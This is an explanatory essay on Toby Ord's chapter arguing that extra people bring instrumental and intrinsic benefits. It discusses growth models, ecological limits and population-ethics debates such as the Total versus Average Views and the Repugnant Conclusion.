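# Toby Ord's "Overpopulation or Underpopulation?" and the value of future people

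## The question Ord asked and the ideas behind it

Toby Ord's *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* (2014) is a book chapter about how many people the Earth should hold. Public discussion of population growth mostly concerns its harms, such as hunger, pollution and pressure on resources. Ord argues that additional people also bring benefits, to others and to themselves, and that judging whether the world has too many people requires weighing those benefits against the harms. He does not say which are greater. If the benefits are, the world has too few people, which he calls underpopulation.

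Ord is an Australian moral philosopher at Oxford who founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members have donated more than $300 million to effective charities, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's staff profile *Dr Toby Ord*. His later book *The Precipice* (2020) is about the risks that could destroy humanity's long-term potential, including extinction.

### From a seminar to a chapter

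The chapter began as a talk Ord gave on 13 October 2011, when the world's population was about to reach seven billion. The talk was part of "Is the planet full?", a seminar series at the Oxford Martin School, a research school of the University of Oxford where Ord held a fellowship. In a first-person summary in the public notice of the event, the Oxford Martin School's *Overpopulation or underpopulation?* (2011), Ord asks whether there are too many people, an acceptable number or too few. He says he will show how future technologies "could create a moral imperative to massively increase our population" in this century and beyond.

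The following week he published a short opinion piece on Practical Ethics, an Oxford philosophy blog, and the Oxford Martin School reprinted it. He wrote that the press had dwelt on the downsides of population growth, and that the upsides "may even outweigh the downsides". One upside he named is that more people make more songs, programs and inventions, which everyone can share. The other is that the extra people themselves gain by existing. He wrote that the first could make life much better only if the world can find the resources to support a larger population.

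Some readers of the blog agreed, one arguing that humans have always found the resources they needed. Another called Ord's condition "a sizable qualifier" and doubted that population growth had brought better art or shorter working hours. A third objected that birth rates are highest in poor places, where the additional people would be hard to feed and educate, let alone train as musicians and programmers. These comments cited no data, but the point about place is valid, and Ord allows in the chapter that some areas may have too many people while others have too few.

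Andrew Sullivan's political blog, The Dish, ran an excerpt from Ord's piece on 26 October in *7 Billion Not Enough For You?* (2011). The blog's one-line introduction presented Ord as welcoming population growth, which is stronger than anything in the piece. The excerpt stops before the paragraph about the extra people's own lives, so the blog's readers saw only half of the argument.

Oxford University Press published the full version in May 2014 as the third chapter of *Is the Planet Full?*, a collection edited by Ian Goldin, then director of the Oxford Martin School. Its ten contributors came from fields including demography, biology, climate science and economics.

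### The debate he joined

Worry about overpopulation had been common since the 1960s. According to the philosopher Jean Kazez (2025), people in that decade feared that high birth rates in very poor countries, together with famine relief from rich ones, would use up the world's resources. She describes this fear as background to Ord's chapter in her class notes, *MODULE 2*, for an environmental ethics course at Southern Methodist University.

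The warning that Ord quotes comes from Paul Ehrlich, a professor of population studies at Stanford. Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was lost and predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s. Ord says Ehrlich was wrong because food production rose very fast in those decades. Ord's larger complaint is that people have framed population in terms of its drawbacks, as a humanitarian problem (more mouths to feed), a geopolitical one (labour supply and migration) and an environmental one (resource use and pollution).

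Ord admits exceptions in a note. Ester Boserup, in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), analysed the historical links between population density and technological change. Julian Simon, in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), argued that creating wealth counters dwindling resources. So the idea that more people can benefit everyone else was not new in 2014. Ord describes Boserup and Simon as concerned with technology and wealth, whereas he also counts the lives of the extra people as benefits. He remarks that he has yet to hear anyone in the mainstream media discuss the loss of this benefit in a smaller population.

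### An ideal number, above or below the present one

Ord argues that population policy should aim at "reaching an ideal level" of population, which may be higher or lower than the present one, instead of preserving the status quo. Whether the population is rising or falling does not settle which, because a growing population can still be too small. Ord asks the reader to suppose that the population fell below a billion. He thinks people would then widely agree that the world had too few people. Anyone who grants this accepts that underpopulation is possible, and the remaining disagreement is about where it starts.

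What governments should do depends on how the costs and benefits compare:

- If the costs strongly outweigh the benefits, overpopulation is a serious problem and governments need to prevent or manage it.
- If the two are roughly equal, governments should put less effort into slowing growth, because the same resources would do more good elsewhere.
- If the benefits outweigh the costs, humanity "might face a duty to increase our population".

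Ord does not choose between these cases. He writes that "No one person has the expertise to arrive at a final answer", and describes his aim as framing the question so that benefits count in it. The second case shows why this framing could matter even to someone who doubts that the world needs more people. If the benefits only matched the costs, current efforts to slow growth would still look excessive.

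The chapter is much more cautious than the 2011 notice. Ord now presents a duty to increase the population only as a possibility that depends on how competing considerations balance, which he declines to judge. The notice's claim that future technologies could make a massive increase morally imperative is gone. Technology has a smaller role, as a way to raise the limits on population or spread the benefits of a larger one. Ord comes closest to a verdict in his conclusion, where he writes that the benefits to others "may be enough to suggest that the planet might be underpopulated".

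Hilary Greaves later made the phrase "ideal number" more precise in *Climate change and optimum population* (2017), distinguishing the number of people alive at one time from the total who ever live. If the same total were spread over a longer period, fewer people would be alive at any given moment. Greaves thinks any real cut in the number alive at one time would almost certainly change the total, though it is unclear in which direction. Ord's question, about the number of people "for the earth to bear", most naturally concerns those alive at one time. But if a life has value for the person who lives it, it has that value whichever century it falls in, so a full account of the benefits would also have to consider the total.

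Greaves also explains that a growing population can count as reduced if it is smaller than it would otherwise have been. There were 7.3 billion people in 2015. For 2050, the United Nations' medium projection was 9.7 billion and its low projection was 8.7 billion. The low projection counts as a reduction in her sense because it is lower than the medium one. Ord likewise asks whether a larger population would be better than a smaller one at the same date.

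### What reviewers made of the volume

The published praise for *Is the Planet Full?* is for the collection as a whole, so it is not evidence for or against Ord's chapter. Rebecca Jarvis, in her *Book Review* (2014) for the London School of Economics, recommended the book to anyone who wants to understand what a growing population means for the present and future. In a passage quoted by the bookseller NHBS, she said the book's strength was that it brought together diverse opinions from different disciplines. Ho and Hoang, reviewing *Is the Planet Full?* (2015) for the *Economic Record*, began from the planet's capacity and the management of its resources, the framing Ord wanted to widen.

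Ehrlich supplied an endorsement, which Ian Goldin reproduces on the book's web page. He called the volume a fine addition to the literature and said it belonged in the library of anyone trying to understand the human future. He added that it sometimes showed "gaps in the knowledge of even excellent scholars". He named no chapter or author, so it is unclear whether he meant the chapter that quotes his failed forecast.

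### Two kinds of benefit

Ord divides the benefits of extra people into two kinds. An *instrumental benefit* is the good that an extra person does for other people. *Intrinsic value*, as he uses the phrase, is the value of a life for the person who lives it. Many philosophers would call this "final value" or "noninstrumental value", but Ord says he prefers the less precise "intrinsic value" because more readers will understand it.

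Ord's example is a childless couple who decide to have a child. The child gives them a relationship they could not otherwise have had, but also costs them money and takes up their free time. Outside the family, the child will affect many people for better and worse, through work, friendships, purchases, gifts to charity and pollution. All these effects on other people are part of the instrumental value of the child's life. Ord says he does not know how to work out whether the good effects outweigh the bad, and that specialists should try. The intrinsic value is how good the child's life is for the child.

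Intrinsic and instrumental value can be added together because Ord defines a person's instrumental value as the sum of all the intrinsic value that the person adds to other people's lives. A new medicine, for example, counts through the lives it improves. The underlying quantity is usually called *well-being*, meaning how good a life is for the person who lives it. A life with well-being below zero is worse for that person than no life at all. Ord himself writes of "happiness" and, more broadly, the value in someone's life, since he thinks a good life may contain more than happiness.

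### The Total View and the Average View

Even if we know how good each life is, we still need a way to compare a small population with a large one. *Population ethics* is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. The survey article *Population Ethics* explains the difficulty using utilitarianism, the family of moral theories on which people should promote well-being. Utilitarians agree on promoting the sum of well-being when the number of people is fixed. The hard question is whether creating more people with good lives also makes the world better.

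Ord traces the problem to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick saw that in a fixed population, whatever raises total happiness raises average happiness in the same proportion. When the number of people can change, one can rise while the other falls. Derek Parfit, one of Ord's doctoral supervisors, made the subject a major part of moral philosophy with *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

There are two classic answers. On the *Total View*, an outcome is as good as the sum of everyone's well-being, and on the *Average View*, it is as good as the average. Ord shows how they differ with two outcomes, (A) 5 billion people with very happy lives, or (B) 10 billion people with lives almost as happy. He gives no figures for happiness, but we can use 80 for each person in A and 75 for each person in B as an illustration.

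| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| Well-being of each person | 80 | 75 |
| Average well-being | 80 | 75 |
| Total well-being | 400 billion | 750 billion |

The Average View favours A and the Total View favours B. With these numbers, the Total View would favour B as long as well-being there stayed above 40, the level at which the totals are equal. Ord adds that anyone who cares how the world goes, not just utilitarians, has a reason to ask which outcome is better.

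Both views also give a rule for adding a single person. Suppose that *n* people exist, with average well-being *a*. A newcomer has well-being *w* and changes everyone else's combined well-being by *e*, which is negative if the newcomer does them more harm than good. The total changes by *w* + *e*, so on the Total View the addition is an improvement whenever *w* + *e* is greater than zero. The new average is (*na* + *e* + *w*) / (*n* + 1), so on the Average View the addition is an improvement only if *w* + *e* is greater than *a*.

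If 100 people each have a wellbeing of 80, and a newcomer with a wellbeing of 75 lowers the others' combined wellbeing by 60 through crowding, the total rises by 15 but the average drops from 80 to about 79.4. If the newcomer instead raised the others' combined wellbeing by 10, the average would rise slightly, even though the newcomer's own wellbeing is below it. This is why, as Ord says, the Average View will typically recommend a smaller population than the Total View, and why both views must account for people's effects on one another.

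Ord does not base his argument on either view, because both face serious objections. He also does not think it is clear that the world has passed the best population size by either standard. The two views explain what it would mean to have too many people, but applying them would require much more evidence about quality of life, the environment and the economy, including the size and sign of *e*.

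## What more people add for everyone else, and what they cost

An extra person can leave everyone else better or worse off, depending on what that person makes and uses up. Ord thinks the most important benefit may come from *information goods*, such as songs, programs and scientific discoveries, whose value lies in a pattern that people can copy.

### The hammer and the song

Ord compares a hammer with a recorded song. Each hammer has to be made separately and serves one user, so it is worth about the same whatever the size of the population. A song takes a lot of work to write and record, but copies cost almost nothing and everyone who wants one can have it, so the song's value grows with the number of potential listeners. Ord applies the same reasoning to novels, recipes, software, inventions, academic research and new political systems.

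Economists call such goods *nonrival*, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, a talk at the Hoover Institution, drew the same contrast with different examples. Only one person can use a given barrel of oil or hour of a surgeon's time, but everyone can use the invention of the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19. (Each dose is still like a hammer. The invention is like the song.)

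A larger population would produce more information goods, and Ord expects the best work to improve. It would also produce "much more dross", but he says people can mostly choose what they watch and read. That reply works for songs but not for weapon designs, because people can't opt out of the effects of a weapon that someone else builds. *Extinction risk and population ethics* (Greaves 2016) suggests that a larger population would speed up science more than it would speed up the institutions that keep science safe, which could raise the risk of extinction.

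More people also help as buyers. Suppose a film on an obscure subject costs $100,000 to make, earns $1 per viewer and appeals to one person in 100,000. With 8 billion people it would have 80,000 viewers and lose money, but with 16 billion it would have 160,000 and make a profit, so someone would probably make it. Ord expects a larger population to sustain many such niches. But as Ord notes, the gain depends on how many people have access to a good and can benefit from it, so connecting people who already exist can provide some of it without any extra births.

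Ord suggests that if the world doesn't need more films, a larger population could give some workers more free time instead. If the population doubled, there would be twice as many information workers, so each could work 20 hours a week instead of 40 and the world would still get as many discoveries and as much art. The workers who make material goods would keep their old hours, because twice as many people need twice as many hammers. If a fifth of all workers produced information goods, for example, the average working week would fall from 40 hours to 36. The calculation also assumes that two researchers working half-time discover as much as one working full-time, which is doubtful in fields where each needs years of training.

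In the 2011 opinion piece that the Oxford Martin School reprinted, Ord wrote that twice as many people in these jobs could bring "roughly twice the benefits". He is more careful in the chapter and gives several reasons to expect less. Some information goods matter only locally. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. People have limited time for films and books, so once they have enough very good ones, another adds little. Ord thinks we are a long way from that point.

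### How much do more people add to growth?

Growth economics offers a way to estimate how fast the returns diminish. In the published paper, Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses a simple model in which everyone both works and comes up with ideas. The stock of ideas, *A*, grows at the rate

α · N^λ · A^(−β)

where *N* is the population and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much larger numbers add to the search for ideas. If λ is 1, twice as many people find ideas twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of their effort is wasted. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows.

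Suppose the population grows at a steady rate *n*. Ideas can grow at a constant rate only if N^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so that their ratio stays constant. N^λ grows at λ*n*, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of *A*, so in the long run ideas grow at λ*n*/β. Income per person is A^σ, where σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, so it grows at λσ*n*/β.

Jones takes his numbers from case studies by Bloom and colleagues (2020). With σ set to 1, they found that β is about 3 if λ is 1, and about 2 if λ is 3/4. Either way, income per person grows about a third as fast as the population.

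| Population | Income per person in the long run |
|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | Grows about 0.33% a year, indefinitely |
| Stays constant | Keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Falls 1% a year | Levels off 60–90% above today's level |

If two worlds' populations grow at the same rate but one is always twice as large, the model with these numbers predicts about 26% higher income per person in the larger world, since the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. This supports Ord's claim that more people benefit everyone else, but the gain is much smaller than "twice the benefits". Income leaves out some of the benefits he counts, such as the enjoyment of free music.

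The case studies are good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but weaker evidence for the model's assumption that more people produce more ideas. For that assumption, Jones cites Michael Kremer's 1993 work on the historical link between population and rising living standards. Causation may partly run the other way, since societies with better technology could feed more people. Kremer also noted that Tasmania lost some of its technology over thousands of years and that the small population of Flinders Island died out, but he thought such cases mattered little for the world as a whole.

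Population is also only one source of economic growth. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a post on the blog For Our Posterity, cites a rough calculation that temporary changes account for 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of annual US growth since the 1950s. Such changes can therefore matter much more than the number of people over a few decades.

### What happens if the population shrinks

When the population falls, each generation is smaller than the last and finds fewer ideas. In Jones's model the ideas still to come add up to a finite amount, so living standards level off while the population dwindles towards zero. He calls this the "Empty Planet" result. If income per person starts at *y*₀ and is growing at rate *g*, and the population falls at rate η, income per person approaches

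*y*₀ · (1 + *g*/(γη))^(γ/λ)

where γ is λσ/β, or about 1/3. If *g* and η are both 1% and λ is 1, income levels off at 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times its starting level. This takes a long time, with the stock of ideas needing 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level. People in this future are richer than people today, so the loss is in the growth they miss.

Jones thinks better education could not make up for falling numbers. Sixteen years of schooling can keep each generation at a high level of skill, but for skill to grow forever, the same sixteen years would have to teach more and more to each new generation, and he knows of no evidence of that. Elsewhere, in a passage the same blog post quotes, Jones describes two other forces that could offset the decline. One is the talent that the world has missed because of underdevelopment in China and India and barriers to women inventors.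 The other is artificial intelligence, which could augment or replace human researchers and so make the supply of ideas depend much less on the number of people.

Jones also explains why parents may choose to have fewer children than would be best for society. They bear the cost of raising a child but do not take into account the ideas the child might give everyone else. He adds that other models of this kind give the opposite result, so his argument does not establish that birth rates are too low.

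A long population decline is more likely than it seemed when Ord was writing. Ord reports that in 2004 the United Nations expected the population to fall eventually, but by 2011 considered this less likely. The UN's 2024 revision again expects a fall, after a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The main reason is low fertility. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman, and Jones cites UN figures from 2019 of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy. The decline is still decades away, and the International Monetary Fund's *Economics Nature's Way* (2021) gives a UN projection that the population will pass 9 billion by 2037.

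Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue against depopulation in their book *After the Spike: Population, Progress, and the Case for People* (2025). The "spike" is the steep rise and then steep fall that world population would show on a long-term graph. Like Ord and Jones, they argue that we gain from other people's discoveries. They add that a fall in population would come too late to do much about climate change. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell called the book one of the most important he had ever read in *Debate* (2025), an online discussion of depopulation.

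Philip Cafaro (2026), in *A new definition of global overpopulation, explained and applied*, takes the opposite view. He blames melting glaciers, dying coral reefs and the loss of birds and insects on "an immense and rapidly growing human economy", and would judge overpopulation by the harm people do to nature at present levels of consumption. On this view, a smaller population could be an improvement even if it made fewer discoveries. The point about timing is also less convincing here than for climate change, because wild species will still need land in the next century.

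### Soft limits and hard limits

Ord thinks that most of what people often describe as limits on population, such as how many people the world's farmland or fresh water can support, are really costs. The population could exceed the limit set by food for a while, for example, but people would then starve. Costs also rise before the population reaches a limit. If fresh water ran short, people would have to exploit more and more wilderness to get it.

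Ord distinguishes two kinds of population limit. A *soft limit* is the population beyond which business as usual leads to disaster. A *hard limit* is the higher population beyond which no available technology or policy can prevent disaster, though he says the boundary is vague. For food, the world is near the soft limit, because it already farms most of its arable land and produces only slightly more food than people need. The hard limit is much higher, because raising animals for meat uses land very inefficiently, and the same land could feed many more people if they ate less meat. People who disagree about whether the world is "near the limit" may therefore be talking about different limits.

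Even if everything goes well, going past a soft limit means that someone has to develop new technology or give up meat. It would be worse if people could adapt but didn't. People in rich countries might keep eating meat as food became scarce, and bid up prices until people in poor countries starved. Ord says we could call this overpopulation or "shocking selfishness". If we always called it overpopulation, even a world of two people would be overpopulated whenever the stronger one took everything. For the same reason, he says, if the Earth can support only a fraction of its people at Western levels of consumption, the problem might be overconsumption rather than overpopulation.

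This is a fair point about who is to blame, but it matters less for deciding how many people there should be. If rich countries will not change their diets, extra people will go hungry whatever we call the problem. Ord accepts this and says the calculation should include limits on what is politically and socially possible.

### Raising the limits

Limits can also move. Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation failed because of the *green revolution*, in which farmers combined new high-yield cereals with irrigation, fertilisers and pesticides and got far more wheat from each hectare. Ord allows that the disaster might have happened under business as usual. The Roots of Progress' *What is the ideal size of the human population?* reports that Ehrlich still put the optimum below two billion people in 2018, and replies that resources are not static, since people moved on to substitutes when they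 ran short of whale oil and guano.

Ord concludes that funding research to raise limits may be one of the best policies against overpopulation, and perhaps easier than preventing births. His examples are genetically engineered crops, fish farming and cheap clean energy, which would relax several limits at once. Eating less meat or paying more for clean technology would also help. But one success with wheat does not show that every limit will be raised in time, and Ord says it is hard to predict which will. New technology can also do damage, as The Overpopulation Project's *What is the optimal human population?* points out in discussing the work of the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta.

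### Dasgupta's estimate

Dasgupta, who led a review of the economics of biodiversity for the British government, thinks humanity is already using nature faster than nature can recover. Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Barrett (2021), in *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals*, express this as

*Ny*/α > *G*

where *N* is population, *y* is income per person, α is now the efficiency with which the economy turns nature's goods into income, and *G* is the rate at which nature regenerates. The left side is humanity's ecological footprint. They use an estimate that it was 1.7 times the right side in 2019, which is why people say that we would need 1.7 Earths.

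Efficiency gains alone are unlikely to close the gap soon. The three economists calculate that if the economy and the damage to nature continued as before, efficiency (α) would have to rise by 10% a year to close the gap by 2030. It rose by 3.5% a year between 1992 and 2014.

Dasgupta (2024), in *How Many People Can Earth Support in Comfort?*, estimates how many people could live sustainably on $20,000 a year each, compared with a world average of about $16,000 in 2019. He treats factories, machines and nature as a single stock of capital, and assumes that output depends on the square root of that stock multiplied by the square root of the number of workers. He estimates this stock from the 2019 world economy, divides it by 1.5 to allow for the overuse of nature, and holds it fixed. The result is about 3.3 billion people, close to the population in 1960. (His rounded figures give about 3.1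 billion.) With 9 billion people, the same method gives about $11,840 each.

Dasgupta says we should read the figure "less as prescription" than as a sign of how quickly people have overstrained nature. He and his co-authors call similar calculations crude because there is so little data. The result also depends heavily on holding capital and technology fixed. In his formula, doubling the population cuts income per person by about 29%, since more people share the same capital. In Jones's model, a population twice as large eventually has incomes 26% higher. Neither figure gives the full effect of a larger population, because Jones leaves out natural resources and Dasgupta leaves out new ideas. The gain in Jones's model also takes generations, while crowding lowers incomes much sooner.

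Dasgupta argues against relying on technology alone to solve the problem. Inventors have little reason to economise on nature, because much of it is free to use and governments subsidise its exploitation by 4 to 6 trillion dollars a year. He thinks our descendants might live better than we do if people paid what nature is worth. This is close to Ord's proposal to raise the limits, but it requires prices to change first.

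He also disputes that rich people's consumption is the whole problem. If average incomes in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from $40,000 to $20,000, he calculates that humanity's demand on nature would fall from 1.6 times the sustainable level to 1.2 times. Sharing the same income more equally might not help. Across 136 countries, Dasgupta and his co-authors find that doubling income raises the footprint by only about a third. By that pattern, if a person with $40,000 gave $15,000 to a person with $10,000, their combined footprint would grow by about 5%. Ord's point about meat still holds, because people can change what they buy without becoming poorer.

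### Animals and wild nature

Ord counts only effects on other people as instrumental value, so he leaves out effects on animals. He mentions wilderness only as a beautiful place we would like to keep, and objects to meat only because it wastes land. His calculation omits the suffering of farm animals and counts the loss of a species only if it makes people worse off.

These harms could be very large. Dasgupta and his co-authors write that humans are driving species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the average rate of the past several million years. The IMF cites an assessment that found 14 of 18 kinds of ecosystem service, such as pollination, in decline. Ord could answer that some of this damage comes from how people live, and that better farming would reduce it. But anyone who thinks that animals matter for their own sake should count the damage that remains, which weakens the case for a larger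 population.

### Above or below the best size?

Greaves finds it unclear even roughly what population size would give people the best lives on average. Larger populations bring economies of scale, but land and some other resources cannot grow with them. She accepts that the world may be overpopulated, but says that people who make this claim rarely base it on "sober analysis". In a separate handbook chapter, *Optimum population size*, she considers several models and again finds it unclear whether there are too many people or too few.

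The climate argument for a smaller population is complicated because peak warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people emit over all time. If the population halved and each person emitted as much as before, humanity might take twice as long to emit the same total. Greaves still thinks a smaller population would probably help, partly because slower warming gives other species more time to move. Rodents can shift their range by about 12 kilometres a decade, while the climate they depend on may move 10 to 20 kilometres in that time.

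She also points out that many arguments for a smaller population rely on a moral assumption. Campaigners say that when there are more of us, there is less for each of us. If that is true, average well-being falls as the population grows, but this does not show that the outcome is worse unless the additional people's lives count for nothing or only the average matters.

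## Whether an extra life is good in itself

In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer asks whether adding happy people is good in itself, apart from its effects on others. Ord argues that it is, mainly by appealing to intuition.

### Britain, Ireland and you

Campaigners against overpopulation often speak of lowering the population by a billion or more. To show how many people that is, Ord asks the reader to think of everyone who has ever lived in the United Kingdom and Ireland, from the first human settlers to the people living there now. The total is hundreds of millions, which is less than a billion. He then supposes that the islands had stayed empty while the rest of the world went on as usual. He thinks this would have been a great loss, even if the islanders had done nothing for anyone else.

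His other appeal is more personal. "You are population too," he writes, and so are your family and friends. If earlier generations had sharply slowed population growth, you might never have been born. He says that if your life is good, this would have been a loss, even apart from your effects on other people.

The islands make a billion people easier to imagine. But both examples involve people who lived, whom we already care about. Few people grieve for the billions who could have been born in the last century but were not. Ord could reply that the islanders would also have been merely possible people if nobody had settled there. The question is whether our greater concern for actual people is a bias or a sound moral distinction.

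### The intuition of neutrality

Many people think that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, the philosopher John Broome calls this the *intuition of neutrality*. He quotes Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

*The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* describes an example from Broome's earlier book *Weighing Lives*. A couple decide not to have a child because they expect to be happier without one. Many people think that the couple do nothing wrong, and that the child's potential happiness gave them no moral reason, however slight, to decide otherwise. Most people think it is bad to create someone who will suffer terribly, so the intuition applies only to a *neutral range* of well-being above that level, which may or may not have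 an upper limit.

Broome argues that scarce resources do not explain the intuition. If new people were unwelcome because they use up food and land, existing people would be unwelcome for the same reason, yet we work hard to keep them alive.

Broome finds the intuition attractive but argues that it is false. In *Population axiology*, Greaves illustrates his objection with a person we could create with a well-being of either 5 or 100. If "neutral" means that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before, the two outcomes are equally good. But the outcome with 100 is clearly better, because it is better for that person and no worse for anyone else.

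Perhaps calling an extra life "neutral" means only that it makes the world neither better nor worse, not that the world is exactly as good with it as without it. Some choices seem to be like this. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, and perhaps neither option was better even though they were not equally good. Broome objects to this version by comparing three outcomes. The numbers below are illustrative, and we suppose that 30 and 60 are both in the neutral range.

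| Outcome | Man's well-being | Woman's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | She does not exist |
| B | 80 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 60 |

B is not worse than A, because it only adds a woman in the neutral range. C is better than B, because it has more well-being, shared equally. So C cannot be worse than A. But going from A to C harms the man, and the only other change is the addition of a woman whose existence is neutral. A harm plus something neutral should make things worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out the harm.

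Broome thinks greedy neutrality has absurd implications for climate change. He cites an estimate that climate change could kill about 7 million people a year by 2100 if the world does little to stop it. It would also change how many people are ever born, probably by a large number. If greedy neutrality were true, that change could cancel out the badness of the deaths, and climate change would probably not be bad. Broome concludes that there is at most one neutral level of well-being. Lives above that level make the world better, and lives below it make the world worse.

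This is a strong argument against giving extra lives no value, but it does not show where the neutral level is. If the level were high, many ordinary lives would make the world worse. Broome also thinks that part of the intuition may be correct as a claim about duty. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by not having one. So even if Ord is right about the value of extra lives, he would need another argument to show that anyone has a duty to create them.

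It is also unclear how many people share the intuition. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues report nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who generally thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They also describe a 2019 survey by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of respondents thought both the child's possible happiness and its possible suffering were morally relevant, while 15% thought only its possible suffering was.

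However, the participants may also have been considering how an extra person would affect the parents or society. A commenter in *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the research, says it is very hard to get people to think only about the new person. Ord's islands have the same problem, since a reader who imagines them empty may regret losing Shakespeare's work rather than the lives themselves. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the experiments for The Unjournal, has only weak confidence in the finding because he expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between.

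### Does never existing deprive anyone?

Another reply to Ord is that nobody is worse off for never existing. If Britain and Ireland had stayed empty, no islanders would have existed to miss out on life. *Person-affecting views* build on this thought, holding that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, so adding happy people is not in itself an improvement.

Ord raises the problem of hellish lives in a note. If we cannot compare a person's life with never existing, then adding people whose lives contain nothing but agony is worse for nobody, yet the world seems clearly worse with them in it. And if a terrible life can make the world worse without making anyone worse off, it is hard to see why a good life could not make the world better without making anyone better off.

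Defenders can answer that being created can make a person worse off if their life is terrible, but cannot make anyone better off, even if their life is good. Caviola and colleagues credit Nebel (2019) with showing that this position is easier to defend than it first appears. Simon Knutsson goes further and denies that positive welfare exists, so he thinks the best population size is zero. His view explains why hellish lives are bad, but it implies that nobody's life has any positive welfare.

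Person-affecting views also disagree about whose well-being counts. Greaves describes five main versions and finds serious problems with all of them.

| Version | How it compares outcomes | A problem |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Counts only people who exist now | If everyone affected is yet to be born, bliss for all is no better than hell for all |
| Actualism | Counts only people who exist at some time in the actual world | If we create people with mediocre lives instead of different people with blissful ones, the mediocre outcome ranks higher |
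| Necessitarianism | Counts only people who will exist whatever we choose | Adding a third option can reverse the ranking of the other two |
| Harm minimisation | Adds up how far each person falls short of the best life available to them | It can be wrong to create someone with a wonderful life if we could have made it even better |
| Widespread incomparability | Does not rank outcomes that contain different people | Bliss for one group is not better than hell for another |

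Necessitarianism implausibly allows an option we do not take to change which of two other outcomes is better. Suppose Ann exists whatever we do. We can create Ben and give them both a well-being of 80, or create him and give Ann 81 and Ben 1. If these are the only options, Ben exists either way, so his well-being counts and the equal outcome is better. If we could also choose not to create Ben, his existence would depend on our choice, so his well-being would no longer count. The unequal outcome would then be better because Ann gains 1, even though Ben loses 79.

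Ord calls the objections to these theories "devastating". They are less damaging to the moderate claim that we have some reason to create happy people but stronger reasons to help those who already exist. But that claim still gives extra lives some value, so it does not justify leaving them out.

### When to stop adding people

Even if extra lives have value, the Total and Average Views imply different best population sizes. Suppose each person in a population of *N* billion has a well-being of *N* × (20 − *N*), so that people first gain from greater numbers and then lose from crowding. The best population is 10 billion on the Average View, with a well-being of 100 each, and about 13.3 billion on the Total View, with about 89 each. The formula is invented, but it shows that the Total View need not imply crowding the Earth until life is barely worth living.

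### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the Total View is that it implies that for any population of very happy people, some far larger population would be better, even though the people in it have lives barely worth living. Derek Parfit pointed this out and called it the *Repugnant Conclusion*.

Ord compares one population with another that has a thousand times as many people, whose lives are each a hundredth as good. If 10 billion people each have a well-being of 100, their total is 1 trillion. If 10 trillion people each have a well-being of 1, their total is 10 trillion, ten times as much. Ord says many people would still judge the larger population inferior. He notes that nobody could face this choice in practice, and that philosophers use such cases because they test a theory clearly.

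The philosophers Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer accept the Repugnant Conclusion and think our reaction to it is unreliable. We may be asking which population we would rather belong to, and that question ignores how many people get to live. We are also bad at imagining large numbers. As Ord says, our mental picture of a trillion people may look much like our picture of a million, while we can easily picture a much worse life. Huemer adds that we may mistake lives barely worth living for bad ones.

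These biases are plausible, but large numbers cannot fully explain the reaction. We can have the same reaction when we compare 10 people at wellbeing level 100 with 10,000 people at level 1, and 10,000 people would fit in a small football stadium.

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, also gives a direct argument that does not assume the Total View. It compares three populations.

| Population | People and well-being | Total |
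|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million |

A+ seems better than A, because the original million are happier and the new people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, more well-being and complete equality. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. Repeating the argument with larger numbers leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

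A few philosophers reject the last step by denying that "better than" must carry over in this way. Huemer replies that someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, with less money. A more promising response is to deny that A+ is better than A, as the Average View does because the average falls from 100 to 2.

### Hell Three and the Average View

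The Average View avoids Parfit's original example, but it has worse problems. If we average only over people alive now, killing anyone less happy than average could count as an improvement. Its defenders can avoid this by averaging over everyone who ever lives, since killing people does not remove them from history. But then whether a couple on an isolated island should have a child depends on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant.

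Averaging over all of history can also change which population the Average View ranks higher. In the earlier example, it ranked 5 billion people with a well-being of 80 above 10 billion at 75. If 100 billion people had already lived with an average well-being of 20, adding the smaller population would raise the all-time average to about 22.9, while adding the larger one would raise it to 25. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue on similar grounds that the Average View can rank a larger future population higher, provided future people are better off than past people.

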